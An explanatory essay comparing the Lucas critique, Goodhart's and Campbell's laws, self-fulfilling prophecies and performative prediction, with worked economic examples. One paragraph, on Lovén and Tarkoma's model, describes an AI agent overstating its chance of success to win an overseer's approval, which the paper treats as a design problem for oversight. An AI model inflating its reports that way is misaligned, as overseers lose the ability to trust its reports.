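# The Lucas critique compared with Goodhart's law, Campbell's law, reflexivity and performativity

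## The Lucas critique: why past relations fail under a new policy

The Lucas critique is an argument about economic policy that the American economist Robert Lucas made in the 1970s. Economists at the time used relations found in past data to predict what a new policy would do. Lucas objected that people adapt their behaviour to policy, so a new policy can change the relations used to predict its effects.

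Several other ideas in social science share this core: people respond to being governed, measured, predicted or described, and their response alters the facts. Goodhart's law and Campbell's law concern statistics that authorities use for control or reward. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about the self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that makes itself true. The financier George Soros uses the word reflexivity for the two-way influence between participants' views of a situation and the situation itself. Performativity, a thesis associated with the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, holds that economic theories, when people use them, change the economic processes they describe. Writers often quote all of these as one idea under different names. Five questions help to tell them apart:

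1. What sets the effect off?
2. Who responds, and do they have to foresee anything?
3. What changes: the measurement, the behaviour or the outcome?
4. Does the original relation break down, or does it come true?
5. What remedy follows?

### The argument step by step

Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), took aim at the large econometric models that economists then used to advise governments. In stripped-down form such a model is one equation:

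y′ = F(y, x, θ, ε)

Here y is the current state of the economy (output, prices, employment) and y′ is its state in the next period. Influences from outside the model, including policy settings such as tax rates, are represented by x, and random shocks by ε. The parameters θ are numbers such as the share of an extra dollar of income that households spend. Economists chose the form of F, estimated θ from past data and treated it as fixed. To judge a new policy, they put a different path of x into the equation and simulated the result.

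The procedure works only if θ stays the same when x starts to follow a different path, and Lucas saw no reason why it should. The numbers in θ summarise decisions by households and firms. A firm's best decision about whether to buy a machine, for example, depends on the taxes and prices it expects. Those expectations depend in turn on the policy rule, which is the systematic way an authority sets its instruments, as opposed to a single decision. Anyone who holds θ fixed while changing the rule assumes that people will go on expecting the old policy after the new one has replaced it.

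Lucas therefore wrote the system with two equations:

x = G(y, λ, η)

y′ = F(y, x, θ(λ), ε)

The letter λ describes the policy rule and η random departures from it. θ is now a function of λ, so a new rule affects the economy directly, by changing the path of x, and indirectly, because people revise their decisions, which changes θ. A simulation with the old θ leaves out the indirect effect. A parameter that stays the same when λ changes is called policy-invariant, or structural.

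Someone who has recorded hundreds of football matches can predict quite well what a team will do in a given position, until the league changes a rule. The economist Thomas Sargent used football in 1980 to argue that "historical patterns of human behaviour often depend on the rules of the game" (quoted in Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, 2017).

Lucas praised the models' short-term forecasting record, but he noted that forecasters achieved it by ignoring data from before 1947, re-estimating their equations often, and shifting an equation's intercept whenever its recent errors ran in one direction. Those habits make sense if θ drifts. A forecaster who adjusts for the drift can be accurate for the next few quarters and still know nothing about the long-run effect of a different policy, so a good forecasting record is no evidence that a policy simulation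 is sound.

### Consumption, investment and the Phillips curve

In one of Lucas's three examples, households spend in proportion to their long-run income, which they estimate from a weighted average of past incomes. An economist who fits spending to past incomes will predict these households' spending well. But if the government announces a permanent income supplement, households that understand the announcement raise their spending by the full amount at once. The fitted equation predicts a gradual increase, because it treats the supplement like any other unexplained rise in income, part of which usually turns out to be temporary. The error fades over time if the supplement is constant, but never does if the supplement keeps growing steadily.

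The investment example concerns a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by implicitly assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But governments offer a credit in a slump because it is temporary, so that firms hurry to invest before it ends. Lucas considered a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one. With a cost of capital of 14 per cent and depreciation of 15 per cent, switching the credit on raised investment about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-credit calculation implied. In this case the old method understated what policy could do, although people often take the critique for a general argument that policy is futile.

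The Phillips curve is the best-known case. It is the statistical regularity, a relation that has held in past data, by which unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Suppose that unemployment u, in per cent, really follows

u = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Firms hire more when prices rise faster than people expected, because they take some of the rise for stronger demand for their own goods. As long as everyone expects 2 per cent inflation, the data will lie along the line

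u = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

An economist who has only figures for inflation and unemployment will find this line, and it will fit well. It seems to show that accepting 4 per cent inflation would bring unemployment to 4 per cent, so the authorities adopt a policy that delivers 4 per cent inflation. At first, while people still expect 2 per cent, unemployment does fall to 4. Once they understand the new policy and expect 4 per cent, the bracket in the true equation is zero and unemployment returns to 5, where it was when inflation was 2. The line in the data has moved up to u = 7 − 0.5 × inflation. The true equation has not changed, but the 6 in the fitted line depended on the old expected inflation.

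In this example only the intercept moves. In Lucas's own version the slope can move too. Sellers in many separate markets see the price of their own good but not the general price level. If the price is unexpectedly high, demand for their good may have risen, which is a reason to produce more, or all prices may have risen, which is not. Sellers divide the surprise between the two explanations according to experience. Let τ² be the variance of relative prices across markets and σ² the variance of the general price level around its expected value. Sellers then put the share

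τ² / (τ² + σ²)

of any price surprise down to their own market, and the response of output to unexpected inflation is proportional to this share. If the two variances are equal, the share is one half. If erratic monetary policy triples σ², the share drops to one quarter, and the same inflation surprise brings only half as much extra output. The more often a government springs surprises, the less each one achieves.

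The same model shows why a standard test for a permanent trade-off between inflation and output went wrong. Economists added up the estimated effects of current and past inflation on output and took the sum as the size of the trade-off. Lucas showed that if inflation is persistent, with part of each period's inflation carrying over into the next, the sum is positive even in an economy where permanently higher inflation does not raise output.

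### What the argument needs, and what it recommends

The critique assumes that people look ahead and revise their expectations when policy changes. It does not require a target, meaning a measured quantity that an authority tries to move to a chosen value or uses as a basis for rewards, so it applies equally to an income supplement or a tax credit. Nor does it require anyone to falsify a statistic. In the worked example, people's behaviour changes, but the figures for inflation and unemployment are accurate throughout. The government does not have to deceive anyone either, and the critique applies most strongly when the authorities announce the new policy openly and people believe them.

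Lucas relied on rational expectations, the assumption that people's forecasts make no systematic errors, given what they know, including the policy rule. Such a forecast is a fixed point, meaning that it is still correct after people have reacted to it. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015), in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, argue that this assumption is one possible solution to the problem and that the problem exists without it. Many readers have instead taken the assumption to be part of the critique itself. Goutsmedt and colleagues seem right, because if people in the worked example learned about the new policy slowly and imperfectly, the old line would still fail, only later and less neatly.

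Lucas concluded that economists should model the things that a change of policy leaves alone, such as people's preferences, the technology of production and the information people have, and then work out how people would behave under the new rule. He thought this feasible only for rules that the public knows and understands. If a government changes course through a series of unexplained decisions, people find out gradually and their response is unpredictable. He argued that economists can estimate the consequences of a rule but have no scientific way to estimate those of decisions that follow no known pattern. He did not claim that fixed rules produce better results than discretion.

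Parts of the critique were old. In 1938 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch distinguished between more and less "autonomous" relations, and thought that only the highly autonomous ones would survive a change of policy. Trygve Haavelmo made a similar point in 1944. Jan Tinbergen and Jacob Marschak, two other pioneers of econometrics, also knew the problem, but as Goutsmedt and colleagues recount, they expected policy to change the structure of the economy only rarely. Lucas himself wrote that earlier authors had at least implied almost everything in his essay. The timing helped him. He finished a draft in April 1973, and by December 1974 American inflation had reached 12 per cent while unemployment was also rising, a combination that the old Phillips curve ruled out.

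### How much it matters in practice

The economists whose models Lucas criticized mostly accepted his logic. Franco Modigliani, a leading Keynesian, had "no objection of principle" to the idea that policy can change the structure of the economy, but he and others disputed the size of the effect. Edmond Malinvaud thought that people notice a policy change only when it affects them directly. Younger Keynesians such as Alan Blinder and Robert Gordon tested their equations on 1970s data and, as Goutsmedt and colleagues report, did not find the instability that Lucas had led them to expect.

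Most later tests have centred on October 1979, when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began to fight inflation much harder under its new chairman, Paul Volcker. If the critique matters in practice, equations estimated before that date should fail after it. Those most at risk are backward-looking equations, which explain inflation and output by their own past values and past interest rates, with no explicit role for expectations.

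Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, used US data from 1966 to 1997 to test the stability of a backward-looking model and two forward-looking models of the kind used in Lucas's remedy. They tested for breaks in 1979, 1982 and 1987, when the Federal Reserve had changed its procedures or its chairman. They could not reject the stability of the backward-looking model, whose p-values (the probability of differences between periods at least this large if nothing had really changed) were 0.19 or higher. They rejected the stability of both forward-looking models, with p-values below one in ten million for the simpler one. Two details weaken this apparent evidence against Lucas. The simpler forward-looking model fitted the data so poorly that its failure came entirely from a shift in average levels. And when Estrella and Fuhrer estimated the break date from the data, they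 could also reject the stability of the backward-looking model, with a p-value of about 0.02.

Because real history runs only once, Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, simulated economies in which people look ahead, so that the critique holds by construction. Halfway through each simulation, he changed the central bank's rule by roughly as much as the Federal Reserve seemed to have changed its own. He then fitted backward-looking equations to 5,000 simulated histories for each case and applied the Chow test, a standard check for whether an equation's coefficients differ between two periods. At the usual 5 per cent level, the test gives a false alarm in about 5 per cent of histories when nothing has changed. It detected the real change in at most 15.8 per cent of histories, and typically in about 6 per cent.

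Rudebusch thought a weak test was an unlikely explanation for this result, because such tests do find breaks in other equations and the coefficients in his simulations barely moved. But when he made the economy about twice as sensitive to interest rates, the detection rate rose to as much as 45 per cent. He also warned that equations that stayed stable through past policy shifts might break down under one outside historical experience.

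Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, replied that the test was indeed at fault. The Chow test assumes that an equation's random errors are equally large before and after the break. In their simulated economy, tougher monetary policy also calmed the economy, and the typical error in the output and inflation equations fell by more than half. This hid the change in the coefficients. The share of 20,000 simulated histories in which the tests detected the break was as follows:

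| Equation | Standard Chow test | Test corrected for unequal errors |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 3% | 17% |
| Inflation | 9% | 45% |

Even the corrected test misses the break in the output equation five times out of six, so a finding of "no break" in samples of this length is weak evidence that none occurred. On actual US data from 1960 to 2005, a corrected test found breaks in the equations for output, inflation and the interest rate, while the standard test found none in output or inflation. The estimated dates, 1981 for inflation and 1983 for output, are consistent with the Volcker explanation but don't prove it, since other things also changed in those years.

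Much of the disagreement stems from different assumptions about how strongly the Federal Reserve responded to inflation in the 1970s. Some estimates suggest that it raised interest rates by less than one point for each extra point of inflation. In standard models, a response that weak leaves inflation unanchored, meaning that many different paths are consistent with rational expectations. Rudebusch's method could not handle this case, so he adjusted the estimates upward to 1.1 points. Lubik and Surico used 0.4 before the change and 1.5 after it, a much more drastic shift. When they tried a milder one, from 1.5 to 2.5, their corrected test detected it in only 16 per cent of histories for output and 23 per cent for inflation. The two results are therefore less contradictory than they look, because a moderate change of rule may leave backward-looking equations almost intact, while a change that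 anchors inflation probably does not.

Lucas's proposal led to today's DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) models, which derive the behaviour of the whole economy from the choices of households and firms. In *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, Hurtado tested a standard one, similar to those that many central banks use, by estimating it on successive 20-year stretches of US data between 1948 and 2011. The estimates varied even for parameters that should not change with policy. The share of capital in production ranged from 0.14 to 0.24, and the response of labour supply to wages ranged from 0.34 to 2.30.

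Hurtado then imagined a policymaker of the 1970s who re-estimates this model every year. With data up to 1967, a cut in interest rates appears to raise output about 2.5 times as much as inflation over three years. With data up to 1973, just after a burst of monetary expansion, the ratio is 1.4. A simple old-fashioned Phillips curve, also re-estimated every year, shifts at about the same time. Even with the kind of model that was supposed to prevent this, the policymaker would have seen an attractive trade-off, tried to use it and watched it shrink, much as Lucas described.

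Hurtado does not claim to have shown that policy caused the shift. Tastes and technology may really have changed, or the model may describe the economy wrongly, which would be enough to produce the shift. Hurtado discusses simulations by Cogley and Yagihashi (2010) in which a model was wrong about how firms set prices. Its supposedly fixed parameters shifted as soon as monetary policy changed, although policy advice based on it did little harm. Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2011) found that parameters also shifted in a model that treats all households as one average household, but that model's predictions about fiscal policy could be seriously wrong.

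## Goodhart's law and Campbell's law: what happens to a measure under pressure

In July 1975, after Lucas had written his essay but before it was published, the British economist Charles Goodhart described a similar failure at a conference in Sydney. Goodhart worked at the Bank of England, and a statistical relation the Bank used to steer the money supply had broken down. "Any observed statistical regularity", he remarked, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." He called this Goodhart's law, partly as a joke. In the paper, *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted in 1984), he looked back on a 1971 reform whose aftermath he found "troublesome and at times unhappy".

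### The equation that failed

In the late 1960s the Bank's economists studied how much money households and firms choose to hold at given levels of income, prices and interest rates, and found the relation fairly stable. A central bank can use a stable relation to work out the interest rate at which people will want to hold the amount of money it is aiming for. According to *The 1981 Budget*, a historical chapter on British monetary policy, this work underpinned the 1971 reform called Competition and Credit Control. The authorities abolished ceilings on bank lending, the big banks gave up their agreement on interest rates, and the Bank planned to control the money supply by changing interest rates.

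*The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a 1974 Bank study by Hacche, tested whether the old relation still held. Hacche fitted equations to data from the end of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. The equation for M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, underpredicted growth in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of them the error was statistically significant. This was an easy test, since each forecast started from the previous quarter's actual money stock. The equation for M1, a narrow measure that excludes time deposits, made only two significant errors. Between the third quarter of 1971 and the first quarter of 1974, M1 grew by about 20 per cent, M3 by about 75 per cent and companies' holdings of M3 by about 100 per cent.

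Hacche attributed most of the failure to the reform, which freed the big banks to compete for large deposits. Companies then moved money into these deposits. When he added the interest rate on them, the M3 equation fitted better. But the estimated long-run response of M3 to income also doubled, from about 0.5 to about 1, so the new interest rate did not fully explain the failure. Some companies borrowed from banks just to redeposit the money, because the banks' lending rates at times lagged behind the rates they paid in the money market. This inflated M3 although the companies had no more to spend.

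Britain first published a money target in July 1976, a year after the Sydney conference, but it had already had an unpublished one. In March 1972 the Chancellor accepted a target of about 20 per cent growth in M3 for the coming financial year. The Bank had calculated from its equations that this much growth was needed to meet the government's plans for output without a significant rise in interest rates. M3 grew by 27 per cent. Only a few politicians and officials knew about the target, so banks and companies can hardly have been responding to it. "Control" in 1975 meant that the authorities relied on the equation when they made policy. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) quotes a variant of the law from the 1984 reprint that fits this meaning better, because it concerns a government that "seeks to rely on" a regularity. Even in this sense control was half-hearted, because the prime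 minister, Edward Heath, resisted the higher interest rates that the new system needed.

Goodhart's original case is therefore very close to the Lucas critique. The authorities changed the rules, banks and companies adapted, and coefficients estimated under the old rules stopped working. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, quotes Goodhart as saying that past relations "depended on the particular kind of policy aim pursued by the authorities", so nothing guaranteed that they would survive a change of policy. In the British case, moreover, the authorities changed the rules partly because the relation had looked so dependable.

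Other shocks could also explain the breakdown, though not how it began. Goodhart (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law*, lists the oil shock, the jump in inflation, a property boom and bust and sharp swings in interest rates, all in 1973 and 1974, but the M3 equation was already making significant errors in the last quarter of 1971. Goodhart was struck that in most countries the relation broke down worst for whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen as its target. In Britain the relation failed for M3 but held up reasonably well for M1. However, M3 also contained the deposits that banks had just begun to compete for, so the British figures cannot separate the effect of using M3 for control from the effect of the banking reform. Hacche pointed out that money in Canada had behaved in much the same way after a similar reform in 1967, before central banks took up monetary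 targets.

### From regularities to measures

Most people know the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote this in 1997, in an article on the auditing of British universities. McIntyre (2000) traces the wording through her and an earlier article by Keith Hoskin. Strathern's example was the upper second, the second-highest class of British degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student. The law was already moving towards this meaning by 1986, when The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* presented it as a law about statistics that give true readings when people only observe them and false ones when people use them for control.

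The two wordings describe different failures. Goodhart's regularity links several quantities, such as money, income and interest rates, and it can break down while all the figures remain accurate. Strathern's sentence is about an indicator, a measured quantity that stands for something harder to observe, as a degree class stands for ability. An indicator fails when it no longer tracks what it stands for. One common cause is manipulation, changing the indicator without changing what it stands for.

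In his encyclopedia entry, Goodhart calls his law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, without the deeper analysis behind the Lucas critique. But he also thinks it contains the core of the critique and is "rather more general", because the authorities respond as well. Once they set a target, they want to show they have met it, so they may change their own conduct or ignore it when the people they regulate manipulate the figures.

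This adds to the critique, since in Lucas's equations the authority follows its rule and only households and firms adapt. But the critique also covers cases without a target, such as Lucas's tax credit and income supplement, so the two ideas overlap without either containing the other. Goodhart's summary of the critique is too narrow. He describes people who adjust their behaviour "so as to meet the target", whereas the firms behind the Phillips curve do not care about the government's target and only want to read prices correctly.

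### Campbell's two laws

Strathern's version is closer to what the American psychologist Donald Campbell had found in his work on evaluating social programmes. Campbell's law predates Goodhart's, as Jeff Rodamar concluded in 2018, because Campbell presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974.

Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, proposed two "pessimistic laws (at least for the U.S. scene)", which people usually quote as one. The first is that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator. The second is that the more the indicator is used this way, the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Corrupting the indicator may only make the record inaccurate, whereas distorting the process does damage even if every figure is correct.

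Campbell used Chicago to illustrate how an indicator becomes corrupted. The city's vote counts were protected by elaborate precautions and its census by very few, yet people trusted the census and distrusted the vote counts. Campbell thought they were right. Votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power. Until shortly before he wrote, nobody had used the census for political decisions, and for decades politicians had ignored even the constitutional requirement to redraw electoral districts after each census. The example suggests that a number's reliability depends more on what it is used for than on how well it is guarded, but Campbell compared reputations, not measured errors.

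Police clearance rates, the share of crimes that the police solve, show both kinds of damage. Drawing on fieldwork by the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, Campbell described how officers responded to pressure to raise the rate. Some corrupted the indicator by not recording complaints, or by recording them only after solving the case. Others changed the administration of justice itself by striking bargains with burglars caught in the act, who got lighter sentences the more unsolved burglaries they confessed to. Skolnick believed that many of these burglars confessed to crimes they had not committed.

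In Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, private contractors gave extra teaching to children who were behind at school, and their pay depended on how much each pupil's test scores rose. The contractors were teaching the answers to questions from the final test. They defended this by saying that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, and they had delivered it. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators as long as teachers aimed at general competence. Once the score becomes the goal of teaching, it stops measuring what pupils know and makes the teaching worse.

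Unlike the households and firms in Lucas's examples, none of these people had to forecast anything. The contractors only needed to know what they would be paid for.

Campbell's remedies concern institutions more than statistics. He wanted to build outside scrutiny into programmes from the start, because an outside evaluator had exposed the Texarkana contractors and the Seattle teachers' union had acted as watchdog in a later experiment. He thought evaluators should judge policies and refuse to judge individual administrators or clients, who will sabotage a measurement that threatens them. He also expected several imperfect indicators to work better than one, though he noted another scholar doubted this. He suggested studying indicators that seemed fairly resistant to distortion, such as the official cost-of-living index.

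That last example is hard to reconcile with Campbell's law, because he had named the same index as one that already guided public decisions. Evidently, using a number to make decisions is not enough to corrupt it. It may matter more whether the people who supply or can influence the data gain from the result. Campbell admitted that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal", and because he picked his cases to illustrate corruption, they cannot show how often indicators remain uncorrupted under heavy use.

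### A correction that anticipates manipulation

Steele called Goodhart's law more pessimistic than the Lucas critique because, as worded, it offers no remedy. Nearly half a century after formulating the law, Goodhart helped to supply one. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study a statistician who fits a formula to unmanipulated past data and then applies it to people who know the formula and can manipulate its inputs.

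Suppose a lender's records show that borrowers' later performance y follows

y = 10 + 2x

where x is some figure on the application form. Past applicants had no reason to manipulate x. Now the lender announces that it will use the formula, and applicants want the highest prediction they can get. Each can shift x by an amount a, at a cost of (4/2)a². Since every unit of x adds 2 to the prediction, an applicant chooses a to maximise

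2a − (4/2)a²

The best choice is a = 0.5. An applicant whose true x is 3 reports 3.5, and the formula predicts 17 when the truth is 16. Every prediction is too high by 2 × 0.5 = 1. A lender who foresees this can lower the intercept from 10 to 9 and keep the slope the same. Applicants still shift x by 0.5, because the slope still rewards it, but the prediction for this applicant is now correct at 16. Each applicant now spends 0.5 on manipulation and gains nothing by it. They keep doing it because an honest applicant would get a prediction that is 1 too low.

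This is a Lucas-style remedy for a Goodhart failure. The lender predicts how people will behave under the new rule from things the rule does not change, namely the cost of manipulation and the true link between x and y, and chooses its formula accordingly. The relation between reported x and performance has shifted, much as the Phillips curve did in the earlier example, but it has not collapsed. It is as informative as before to anyone who knows the size of the shift.

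The right correction depends on how hard x is to manipulate. If the difficulty depends on the percentage by which people change x, those with a high x will add more to it, and the lender has to lower the slope. With the same numbers, the slope would fall from 2 to about 1.46. The error also grows with the square of the slope, so halving the slope cuts the error to a quarter. Machine-learning methods that shrink slopes to avoid fitting noise therefore also reduce this error.

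All this assumes that everyone faces the same cost and that the lender knows it. Suppose instead that half the applicants can manipulate x at half the cost. They shift it by 1, and their predictions rise by 2, while everyone else's rise by 1. Lowering the intercept by 1.5 corrects the average, but predictions are still 0.5 too high for the applicants who manipulate more easily and 0.5 too low for the rest. Hennessy and Goodhart cite work by Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik showing that such differences make it impossible to remove the bias completely. As these differences grow, the indicator increasingly measures skill at manipulation, and the relation comes closer to the collapse Goodhart described.

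Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, show that a decision can be right even when it is based on false reports. In their model an agent, such as an AI system asking for permission to act, reports how likely its action is to succeed. It loses reward for inaccuracy, but a high enough report earns approval. Suppose its overseer wants to approve actions with at least a 60 per cent chance of success, the penalty is the square of the misstatement, and approval is worth 0.04 to the agent. If the approval threshold is 0.6, an agent that believes the chance is 0.45 will report 0.6, because the penalty of 0.0225 is less than approval is worth. If the threshold is 0.8, an agent that believes the chance is 0.6 has to overstate it by 0.2, and the penalty exactly equals the value of approval. Agents that believe the chance is lower don't gain by overstating it that far, while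 those that believe it is higher get approved, so the overseer approves the right actions on the basis of inflated reports. Lovén and Tarkoma observe that Goodhart and Lucas both warn of behaviour that shifts once people know the measure or the policy. In their model the overseer takes that shift into account when choosing the policy.

### Effects that need no response

Some cases now called Goodhart's law involve no human reaction. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use the term for any case in which optimising a proxy destroys its statistical relationship with the goal. They distinguish four types (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) and acknowledge that these do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

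The regressional type is a statistical effect. Suppose a test score is ability plus luck, and the two vary equally and independently. A school that admits applicants who scored 20 points above average should expect their ability to be only about 10 points above average, because selecting for high scores also selects for good luck. This happens even if the applicants don't know that the school uses the test.

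In the extremal type, a relation that holds over the ordinary range fails outside it. Wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above a certain altitude, so extrapolating from readings near the ground gives wrong predictions higher up. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that the outcome of pushing a proxy depends on how often extreme values occur. In one of their examples, extreme values of the goal are rare, extreme gaps between proxy and goal are common, and pushing the proxy too far harms the goal.

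The causal type arises from the regulator's own intervention. For example, someone who builds many windmills where the wind is strong will slow the wind. Steele gives an example involving people. Sales of wedding rings may predict births, but a government that restricts ring sales will not reduce the birth rate, because couples can marry or have children without rings. Only the adversarial type requires someone with their own aims who reacts to the regulator, and Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law in this type.

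The Lucas critique applies only when people respond to a policy, so a remedy that predicts their reactions doesn't help when a measure fails because of luck or bad extrapolation. This distinction matters even for Goodhart's observation that the measures of money central banks chose failed worst. The banks had picked the measure whose past relation with income looked most stable. If several measures were about equally dependable, the one with the best record had probably been lucky, and its performance would have worsened most even if nobody had reacted to the policy. Such luck is unlikely to explain eight significant errors in ten quarters, but it may explain part of the pattern Goodhart saw across countries.

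## Self-fulfilling prophecy and reflexivity: beliefs that change their own object

Lucas, Goodhart and Campbell wrote about people who respond to an authority, such as a government, a central bank or a police department. Robert Merton's examples require only that people act on a belief about their situation, whether or not an authority is involved.

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, started from the sociologist W. I. Thomas's remark that situations which people define as real "are real in their consequences". Merton's idea is narrower than Thomas's, which applies to any belief that people act on. A self-fulfilling prophecy begins as a false belief that leads people to behave in a new way, and their behaviour makes the belief true. Believers can then cite what happened as proof that they were right all along.

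### A false belief that comes true

Merton's main illustration is a fictional bank in 1932. The Last National Bank is healthy, but a rumour is spreading that it is insolvent, meaning it owes more than it owns. One Wednesday, two dozen factory workers who are normally paid on Saturday queue at the counter. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it, and the longer queue alarms still more. By the end of the next day the bank really is insolvent.

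Merton gives no figures, but a simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the bank owes its depositors 100 and has 40 in cash and loans worth 70, so it is solvent with 10 to spare. If it has to sell loans in a hurry, it gets only five-sevenths of their value. The bank can pay the first 40 of withdrawals in cash. If withdrawals reach 65, it has to sell half its loans to raise the other 25, which leaves it with loans of 35 against deposits of 35. If depositors withdraw any more, it can no longer repay everyone, and the rumour, which was false at first, has become true because enough of them acted on it.

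Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds a condition that he finds implicit in Merton: at least some of the people involved must mistakenly think their belief reflects the facts, when it is producing them. But a bank run doesn't depend on this mistake. A depositor who knows that the bank is sound, but expects everyone else to run, has just as good a reason to withdraw. As Biggs points out, withdrawing money needlessly costs depositors little, while leaving it in a failing bank may lose them everything.

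Merton was mainly concerned with racial discrimination in the United States. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers who undercut wages. After the First World War many Black workers were unemployed, and employers facing strikes offered them jobs they could not otherwise get. Thousands accepted, which seemed to prove the unionists right. Merton argued that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, noting that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where the unions later admitted Black workers. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because unions may have been more willing to admit Black workers where strikebreaking had already declined.

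Biggs questions another of Merton's cases for a different reason. White Americans spent little on Black schools, supposedly because they thought Black pupils were less able, and then cited the small number of Black graduates as evidence. If the belief was only an excuse for hostility, and they would have withheld the money anyway, the belief did not cause the outcome.

Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting a belief at random. In a well-known design from 1968, researchers tell teachers that certain randomly chosen pupils have unusual promise. Biggs cites a pooled analysis of such experiments that used IQ tests. Under the most favourable conditions, 63 per cent of the chosen pupils scored above the median of the others, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the belief had no effect. Outside experiments, though, teachers' expectations mostly match their pupils' earlier results,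 so there are fewer false beliefs to come true.

Merton wanted to stop self-fulfilling prophecies by changing institutions. He did not think education campaigns would work, partly because many teachers shared the prejudices they would have to correct. Deposit insurance was an example of institutional change. Once the US government insured bank deposits, depositors had little reason to withdraw their money even if they believed a rumour that their bank was failing. Bank suspensions had averaged 635 a year in the 1920s and 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929. They averaged 28 a year in the twelve years after deposit insurance and other banking laws came in.

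Runs on sound banks probably account for only a small part of that fall. Some states had their own deposit insurance before the federal scheme, and Biggs reports an estimate that it halved the number of suspensions due to runs in the 1920s. But runs caused only a small proportion of all suspensions. Studies of bank failures in the 1930s, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932, found that the banks that failed already differed in fundamental ways from those that survived, and many of the rumours that came true may therefore have been accurate from the start.

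Deposit insurance was a new policy rule that worked by breaking the statistical link between rumours and bank runs. Lucas warned governments that a new rule can break such links, whereas Merton wanted them to do it on purpose. Their starting points differ more, because in the Phillips curve example the old relation fails after the authorities change their policy, while at Merton's bank the belief comes true without any change of rule. Someone who had only the bank's records would notice nothing odd, since depositors feared insolvency and it then happened.

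### Can a published forecast be right?

Merton mentioned the opposite case only in a footnote. A "suicidal", or self-defeating, prophecy fails to come true because it changes people's behaviour. This is a serious problem for anyone who publishes forecasts, and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had already argued in 1928 that it was insoluble. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his argument that any economic forecast with enough authority would set off economic activity that altered the outcome and necessarily invalidated the forecast.

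Two replies appeared in 1954, both about whether a forecast could change what happens and still be correct. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani, who later replied to Lucas, studied price forecasts. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leading party (the bandwagon effect) or towards a trailing one (the underdog effect). Researchers still disagree about how strong these two effects are, according to Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*.

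Suppose a traffic service forecasts how full a road will be, from 0 for empty to 1 for full. Some drivers avoid the road if they expect it to be busy, so that announcing p produces an actual figure of

0.8 − 0.5p

If the service says nothing, drivers expect a clear road and it ends up 0.8 full. If the service announces 0.8, so many drivers stay away that the road is only 0.4 full. Morgenstern would have expected this. But the equation p = 0.8 − 0.5p has a solution, about 0.533, and if the service announces that number, the road will be 0.533 full. This forecast is a fixed point because it is still right after drivers respond to it.

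A correct forecast exists whenever the outcome responds to the forecast continuously, meaning without jumps. This can be shown on a square graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1. The curve that links them runs from the left edge to the right edge. Forecast and outcome are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve starts on or above this diagonal and ends on or below it, so an unbroken curve must meet it at least once.

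Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social forecasting are those a forecaster would face even if nobody heard the forecast. That is too optimistic, because their proof shows that a correct forecast exists but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster has to know the whole response, including how far people will believe the forecast. If only half the drivers in the example take notice, the outcome is 0.8 − 0.25p and the correct forecast is 0.64. If a service announced 0.533 instead, the road would be 0.667 full.

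The service can sometimes find a correct forecast by trial and error. If it announces each day the figure it observed the day before, its forecasts run 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55 and approach 0.533. If drivers react three times as strongly, the outcome becomes 1.4 − 1.5p, within the limits of 0 and 1. A correct forecast still exists, at 0.56, but if the service starts near it and uses the same method, its forecasts will move further away each day.

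In some cases no correct forecast exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that this can happen even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless the forecast rests on a very narrow class of data. It can also happen when the response to a forecast jumps at some threshold, as when schools give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of success is below a cut-off. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, constructs an event whose probability is 0.01 higher than the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 lower if it is more than 0.5. Any single forecast is therefore wrong, but a forecaster who picks at random between 0.5 and a number just above it will be right on average.

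Perdomo proves that forecasters can find such randomised forecasts efficiently by learning from repeated outcomes, whether or not the response has jumps. This largely answers Morgenstern's objection for a school that makes thousands of predictions about pupils, but it is less useful for forecasting a single election.

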